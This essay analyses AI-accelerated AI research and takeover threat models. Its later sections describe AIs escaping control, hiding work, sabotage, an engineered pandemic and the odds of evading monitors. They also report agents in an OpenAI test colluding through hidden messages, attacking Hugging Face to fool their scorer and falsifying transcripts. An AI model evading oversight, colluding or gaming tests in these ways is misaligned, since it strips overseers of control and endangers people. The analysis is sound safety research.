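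The forecast dates have moved in both directions. The December model predicted automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modeled AI's contribution to research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and brought Lifland's forward from mid-2032 by a similar amount. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again and reported more confidence in the evidence behind them. Because a change in method can move a forecast by several years, the order of the stages is probably more informative than the dates.

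METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that large gains in research output may not require a singularity. Its model uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. This increase requires computing power to keep growing, but not superhuman research taste.

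### Loops through chips and industry

AI could both increase the supply of computing power and use it more efficiently. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the third, AI and robots help build the chips and the factories and power plants they depend on, so the loop eventually involves much of the industrial economy.

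The software loop can run fastest because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately. A new chip has to be designed and manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. But the slower loops avoid the software loop's main weakness, which is that it is limited to a fixed stock of computers. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, faster software progress may have to wait until the other loops supply more hardware.

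Money connects the feedback loops because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. A company can benefit from this long before AI has much effect on the wider economy, although much of the money currently comes from investors who expect future revenue.

Several weak loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, and the total must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Their figure of 9 percent per index point, against a threshold of 15 percent, gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. The economic loops would then have to contribute more than about 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of their strength, because it depends on how much extra revenue or output a given improvement in AI brings.

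Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky applies most directly here. He argued that economies full of such loops still usually grow at a steady exponential rate. This time might be different because AI could replace the human labor that has limited the other loops. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. We don't know which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest.

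People also have more opportunities to interrupt the industrial loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop could run in existing data centers, and outsiders might not know it had started.

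## How far AI has taken over AI research by late 2026

A software loop could start inside a company without outsiders noticing, so much of the evidence about it has to come from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal measurements in 2026, most of which count activity, such as lines of code, experiments and hours of agent time. METR (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to this work from faster progress in finished models' capabilities. That progress is harder to measure because it shows up only once a better model exists, and because people, AI and extra computing power all contribute to it.

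### Code, agents and experiments

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

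Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have had anyone spend four years on those errors, so Claude did not free up that much of anyone's time for research.

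OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, with several agents often working at once. It doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people, because an hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding a serious bug.

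The average number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. High-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured the share by volume of text, which probably understates planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes fewer words than writing its code. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

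Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI still believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its activity figures, because the work that is hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest.

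### How much faster people work with AI

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) concluded that another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, citing the sample size and the way Anthropic framed its questions.

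Randomized trials avoid relying on people's impressions. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) gives the results of both.

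| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed developers down in the first trial and seems to have sped them up in the second, though the confidence intervals for both estimates from the second trial include zero. METR considers these later estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

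This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 80 percent of the time on two of them and nothing on the rest. AI saves 16 percent of the total time, but if the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR (2026) also surveyed people in early 2026, who said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure, and three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew that developers often misjudge such gains. Before that survey, METR (2026) analyzed records of work by seven of its technical staff in January and estimated that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true benefit, since finishing a task ten times as fast doesn't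 make people ten times as productive if they took it on only because AI made it quick.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't directly measure the speed of real training runs. But because the models faced the same exercise, their results show how much better they became at pursuing a fixed goal that a computer can measure.

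Claude agents have also worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

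To test judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It found 129, showed Claude models only the work before each one, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

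This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen poorly, and most sensible alternatives had a good chance of winning. In another 127 moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose poorly in more than 68 percent of them. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because both models faced the same moments.

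*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. A model or an expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but the same AI programmer always writes the code, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each participant gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, over at most five days. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard.

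Each participant's score measures how efficiently they use the chip. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

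Recent models need far less computing power to match an expert, but the quality of their final results has improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months on a scale set by the experts' scores.

Experts also remained better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. An AI classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but it found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not require such originality.

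TasteVal probably makes AI look better than it would in a real laboratory, because participants can check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. TasteVal also provides the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving.

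Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated that if research taste in leading laboratories improved as fast as it does on their tasks, the chance of a taste-only singularity in the AI Futures Model would rise from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it leaves out the parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure.

Another test suggests that AI is weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test rewards agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the rest of the field would also score badly. Researchers also don't always agree about such choices. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark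 from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of safety research proposals, and estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time.

### The limit set by the remaining human work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its share instantly, people still need ten days for the rest, so the project can be at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI is ten times as fast as people, its share takes nine days and the whole project takes 19, making it about 5.3 times as fast as before.

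| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

AI can write most of a company's code without making its research several times faster. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time, automating all of it makes the project only a third faster. Waiting for experiments limits the speed-up further. If AI could instantly do 90 days of the work in a 100-day project, the project would go ten times faster. But if the project also needed 25 days of training runs that AI couldn't shorten, the total would fall from 125 days to 35, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

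The calculation assumes that every project keeps needing the same mix of human and AI work. Tadepalli gets a much higher limit, about 370 at 90 percent automation, by assuming that AI work can replace some of the scarce human work. For example, a team might run many extra tests instead of having an expert carefully choose which one to run.

Human review became a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic once its engineers began to produce much more code. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Automating review raises the limit, but the work people still have to do then becomes the next bottleneck. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were all that remained for people, Amdahl's law would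 allow a speed-up of more than tenfold.

### Whether overall progress has sped up

The most direct evidence on progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews. METR estimates that growth on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

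METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is far less than the fourfold output that staff reported or the eightfold rise in code, but all three figures could be right. With an exponent *a* of 0.4 in the growth equation, four times the research effort produces about 1.7 times the progress.

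*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR is less sure about the role of AI in late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR adds that much of what Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways, so even full access did not settle the matter.

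Anthropic's own judgement changed over the autumn. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was more definite than the evidence.

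On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. By early November, Anthropic had said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that it already has.

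### Whether the loop has closed

AI already helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement and notes that progress is several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

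These extrapolations depend on whether the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old rate of progress, it would make six years' worth in the next three years. If its pace instead doubled every year, to four, eight and then sixteen times the old rate, it would make 28 years' worth. METR's estimate covers only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to show which path Anthropic is on. A twofold speed-up also doesn't establish that the loop can sustain itself, because that depends on how much each gain adds to the next.

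AI can't yet build its successor without people. METR's staff were uncertain in September but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

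Anthropic acknowledges that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and that today's training methods might never produce the ability to do it well. But it argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. TasteVal provides evidence that AI is getting better at designing experiments, but there is much less evidence that it is getting better at choosing problems.

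AI research could also speed up a great deal before AI can do it without people. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report partly because its argument didn't account for this possibility.

If the loop starts to compound, the speed-up should keep growing even if staff numbers and computing power grow no faster than before. But capability scores reflect research that has already happened, so outsiders might not see this until months after it began.

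## How capable an AI would have to be to end the world

An AI, or a group of AIs acting together, is capable of ending the world if a determined attempt by it to kill or permanently disempower humanity would probably succeed in the world as it stands at the time. This has to be judged separately from how fast AI is improving, because AI could double the pace of its own improvement and still be unable to threaten humanity. It also depends on what people have let AI control, since a less advanced system could threaten everyone if it were in charge of enough machinery.

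### Ability, intention and the point of no return

Whether an AI would try to end the world, and who would decide that it should, are separate questions. The legal scholar Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI that had never improved itself might still hack, deceive people or control weapons of its own accord. People could also use such an AI deliberately, for example in a biological attack. An AI acting alone needs more ability than one with a human partner, who can supply money, premises and physical labor.

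Salib compares the dangers of AI short of superintelligence to nuclear war and pandemics. Either could kill a huge number of people without ending humanity's control over its future. A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would leave 83 million, who might rebuild. Permanent disempowerment could in principle happen without any deaths, if people lost every means of taking back control.

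The outcome may also be settled long before anyone can see it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, defines the point of no return as the day people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that suit people), and rivals will soon release their own. The takeover might take years, but it would already be too late to prevent.

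In another example, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and its use has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. No AI in that world can defeat humanity yet, so the point of no return can come before world-ending capability. It can also come afterward, if people still have time to shut down a dangerous AI that has not acted. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually, and may have begun losing it years ago.

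### Defeat by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many copies of it. Many accounts of an AI takeover instead involve a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody else could imagine. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky sets motive aside and asks what would happen if AIs with human-like skill at research and planning worked together to overthrow humanity. He defines defeat as the AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

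His numbers depend on AI needing much more computing power to train than to run. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that one copy then uses 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year, which is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

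Today's training runs are much smaller. The biggest of 2025 used about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would run only about 32,000 copies for a year, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs. But companies have far more computing power than one training run uses. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, which makes a very large AI workforce plausible.

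The AIs would still have to acquire things in the physical world. Karnofsky suggests they could earn money, recruit people through threats or promises, and operate robots. He doubts people could simply switch them off. The AIs might appear to be doing their company's work while doing something else, or move to servers that human allies rented for them. From there they could grow until governments hesitated to attack, especially if the scale of the threat was unclear.

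Keeping the number of AIs small might not be enough either. If many computers could run the AI, a single copy could multiply by breaking into enough of them. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

All these steps are possible, but Karnofsky gives little evidence that they would work against people who were trying to stop them. He expects some warning signs and compares the AIs to rebels who mostly behave until they see a chance to win. But many rebellions fail, and unlike most rebels, the AIs would depend on their opponents for electricity.

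### Whether AIs would act together

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AIs being on the same side. If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep one another in check. He replies that this balance of power won't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against us. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect few sides. He argued that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three models, there are really only about ten minds.

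Even copies of one model might not cooperate, since they have different tasks and see different information. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, in which each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave one another messages.

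METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings within hours, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

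One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

This incident supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs could coordinate, at least when they are copies of one model. Nobody had told these agents to work together, and they did so even though it disadvantaged them somewhat. But most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether the AIs of rival companies would cooperate. The investigators also describe an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

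The break-in was far from a threat to humanity. The agents were trying to get a test score, and activity on their message board dropped sharply after many of their runs ended. Karnofsky's calculation involves about 250,000 times as many AIs. The agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined, but only in small tests. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

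The evidence is also incomplete. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyze the records. They did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit each new model, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on the company's systems, the agents might be able to seize power.

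Cotra's comparison is mainly about how AIs behave, including how widely they cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how much they deceive. The later steps also require people to hand over much of their work and authority to AIs. One reader of her essay listed possible ways to complete a takeover, such as a robot uprising or an independent industrial base, and thought most would not be available within six months.

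### A takeover before superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which defeats humanity before becoming superintelligent. SuperSummary's study guide to the book lists the events in order.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| First night | Sable works on mathematics problems using 200,000 chips and finds a way to influence its own later training |
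| After its release | A stolen copy runs on 2,000 chips outside Galvanic's control and coordinates the others |
| Next five months | Sable gathers money, computers and human helpers |
| Before the pandemic | It sabotages rival AI projects |
| The pandemic | Sable secretly causes it, and people devote the world's AI chips to Sable's search for cures |
| Six months into the pandemic | A tenth of humanity has died, and resistance to automation has disappeared |
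| Three years after leaving the laboratory | Sable comes to understand its own workings, redesigns itself and becomes superintelligent |

Sable tries to improve itself soon after it escapes, but gives up because further training would change its goals and it doesn't understand itself well enough to make the changes by hand. It also has a reason not to kill everyone immediately, since, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, the data centers would fail if nobody maintained them. Sable needs people until robots can replace them, so it can cause a catastrophe well before it can survive without humans.

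In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. They think Galvanic could just as plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have led directly to superintelligence, but they thought readers would find such a fast story less believable. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives another reason in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says they wanted to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so they chose an AI that can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity.

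Sable is still far from an ordinary human mind. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) compares it to a "moderately genius human", but one that can copy itself, think much faster than people and work without rest. On its first night, its thinking runs to more than a trillion steps. At one English word per step, a person would need 14,000 years to get through them, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own video version. The video replaces this single mind with many copies of something more like today's models, which brings the story closer to Karnofsky's argument.

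Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to the invented technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips. He thinks it was added to make one AI turn from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. He finds a scenario more natural in which people gradually hand control of the economy to AI because it makes economic sense, without realizing that the AI has its own goals.

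Clara Collier makes a related criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book in Asterisk magazine. She argues that the book's near-certainty of disaster depends on a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. If AI improves continuously, in her view, people should have more than one chance to learn how to control it. Harms replies that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might teach people something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

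### What an AI would be up against

Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the takeover step remains unproven because intelligence is not the same as power. People could have stopped Sable at many of the obstacles it overcomes. Tighter security might have prevented it from copying itself, and cheap AI monitors could have checked its messages for signs of a plot. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, billions of capable AI agents might be able to help people defend themselves. Kraus also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting AI.

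In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that better defenses would help a little, but they expect a superintelligence to find a route nobody had thought to block. They add that any AI smart enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

These replies are less convincing when the attacker is only about as intelligent as people. If AI is dangerous mainly because there are so many copies, defenders with as many AIs of similar ability might hold it off, provided those AIs stayed loyal. Kraus thinks the defenders' AIs might avoid widespread collusion even if their goals weren't perfectly aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could steer them well enough.

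Even successful defenses might only delay the problem. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a future in which AI-built defenses stop the early attempts at takeover, but nobody fully solves the alignment problem and partly aligned AIs eventually become dominant. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is more hopeful about such a period. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he argues that the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them.

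An attacker might also lack the knowledge it needs. In a reply to Harms, Collier writes that the biologists she has consulted doubt that AI could do the bioengineering in these stories without many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. Existing data may be too sparse and simulations too inaccurate. She has similar doubts about how far intelligence alone can improve persuasion and prediction.

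Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn more from existing data, design technology that works despite the remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time, but doubts that it would make advanced inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans. Slow experiments would be less of an obstacle to a plan that relied on existing machines and people's willingness to hand them over.

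AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. This dependence gives humanity some leverage over an AI that needs to keep running, as Sable does. It offers much less protection against an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, or a person who uses AI to kill. The leverage will shrink if robots can maintain power stations and build chips without human help.

### Why the bar moves

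Collier calls taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that success depends on both the AI and the world it faces. She thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AI would outperform human experts but still couldn't defeat humanity alone. The outcome in that range would depend largely on how people and other AIs responded. The same AI might be harmless on one isolated computer but able to overpower humanity if 100 million copies were running factories and armed forces.

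| Change in the world | Ability an AI would need |
|---|---|
| Better security and monitoring | More |
| More AIs that reliably help defenders | More |
| More copies willing to work together against humans | Less |
| Robots that can keep power and chip production going | Less |
| Wider access to money, laboratories and weapons | Less |

Better monitoring makes each takeover attempt less likely to succeed, but more attempts make it more likely that at least one will. Suppose a takeover requires ten secret steps, and defenders have a 10 percent chance of detecting each one. The AI gets through all ten undetected 35 percent of the time. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 30 percent, it gets through only 3 percent of the time. But if 20 groups of AIs each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be about 44 percent. Real attempts wouldn't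 be independent, because each failure could help defenders stop the next.

Wider use of AI can raise or lower the level of capability an AI would need to end the world. A government that uses AI to protect its networks may also be giving that AI access to them. A company that runs more copies of a model to find security flaws has more copies that could exploit those flaws. Whether the required level rises or falls depends on how reliably those AIs do what people intend.

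World-ending capability could therefore arrive without any jump in intelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch an alternative to the Sable story. In this version there is never a breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy and works independently for longer and longer, while people patch its faults as they appear. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs become capable of pushing humanity aside if they act together. This could happen because a company gives an existing model control of a few more factories, or because another robot plant opens, even if no model improves that day.

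## Which stage would come first

World-ending capability could arrive before any rapid gains in AI itself, for example if opening one more robot plant made existing AIs able to overpower humanity. It could also follow those gains, either within days or years later. The order affects how much warning people would get and which precautions would help.

Tamsin Leake's notation makes the possibilities easier to compare. X < Y means X happens before Y, X ≪ Y means X happens long before Y, and X ≈ Y means they happen close together. Whether a day or a year counts as long depends on the context. Leake applies the notation to events such as an AI becoming able to escape its developers' control, to influence the world significantly, or to destroy the Earth. Another is an AI gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a position so strong that nobody can switch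 the AI off or change its goals.

The time between stages can matter as much as their order. If an AI visibly changes the world long before it has a decisive advantage, people get a warning and may still be able to stop it. If it gains the advantage first and waits to act, the first visible sign comes too late. Leake expects an AI to become able to destroy the Earth at about the time it becomes able to escape, but acknowledges that the world might resist.

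General intelligence, rapid gains and world-ending capability can come in six orders, or 13 if some of them can coincide. Humans reached them in roughly the order listed, and the first gap was much longer than the second. People had modern brains for well over 200,000 years before farming and industry made their power grow quickly. Nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest humans have come to being able to end the world, followed about 170 years after the industrial revolution began. This history is a poor guide to AI, because humans first had to develop the science and industry that such weapons require, and AI will start with both.

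### Illustration 1: two uncertain thresholds

Suppose we could place both thresholds on a single scale of AI capability. To use made-up numbers, our best guess might be that rapid gains begin at 10 and world-ending capability at 13. If each guess has a standard deviation of 4, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within 4 points of it.

Rapid gains probably come first, but the two ranges overlap substantially. If the errors in the two guesses are independent, the gap between the thresholds has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. There is then about a 30 percent chance that the gap is negative, meaning that world-ending capability comes first.

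The errors may well be correlated. If AI needs more planning skill than we think to run its own research, it probably also needs more to take over the world. If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is 4√(2(1 − ρ)), or about 2.5 when ρ is 0.8. At that value, world-ending capability has only a 12 percent chance of coming first.

| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
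| Rapid gains first by more than 2 points | 57% | 65% |
| Within 2 points of each other | 24% | 32% |
| World-ending capability first by more than 2 points | 19% | 2% |

Someone who thinks rapid capability gains require less ability than ending the world should still take seriously the possibility that world-ending ability comes first, unless they also think the two thresholds depend on much the same skills. Putting both thresholds on a single scale of ability is a simplification, since an AI can be excellent at research and poor at everything a takeover requires. The world-ending threshold also moves as people change their defenses and give AI more control.

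### Rapid gains first

AI research suits AI better than overpowering humanity does. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so an AI needs no robots, laboratories or human accomplices. Many results are easy to check, which makes the work suitable for reinforcement learning. Companies also want AI to do this research and provide the computers, data and staff for it, whereas people would resist an AI that tried to overpower them.

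AI progress has already sped up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

If a doubled pace counts as rapid, rapid gains have probably come first, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near able to defeat humanity. If "rapid gains" requires a tenfold pace or a self-sustaining loop, the order is still unknown.

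AI may need help to get from engineering to research, because research takes more than engineering. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a test based on two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Researchers from Princeton University and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper and ample resources. The papers' authors then graded the model's work as they would a conference submission.

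The model solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of its papers. It committed early to a narrow set of approaches and had trouble abandoning the unpromising ones. The reviewers found no original contribution in either paper and called the prose impenetrable.

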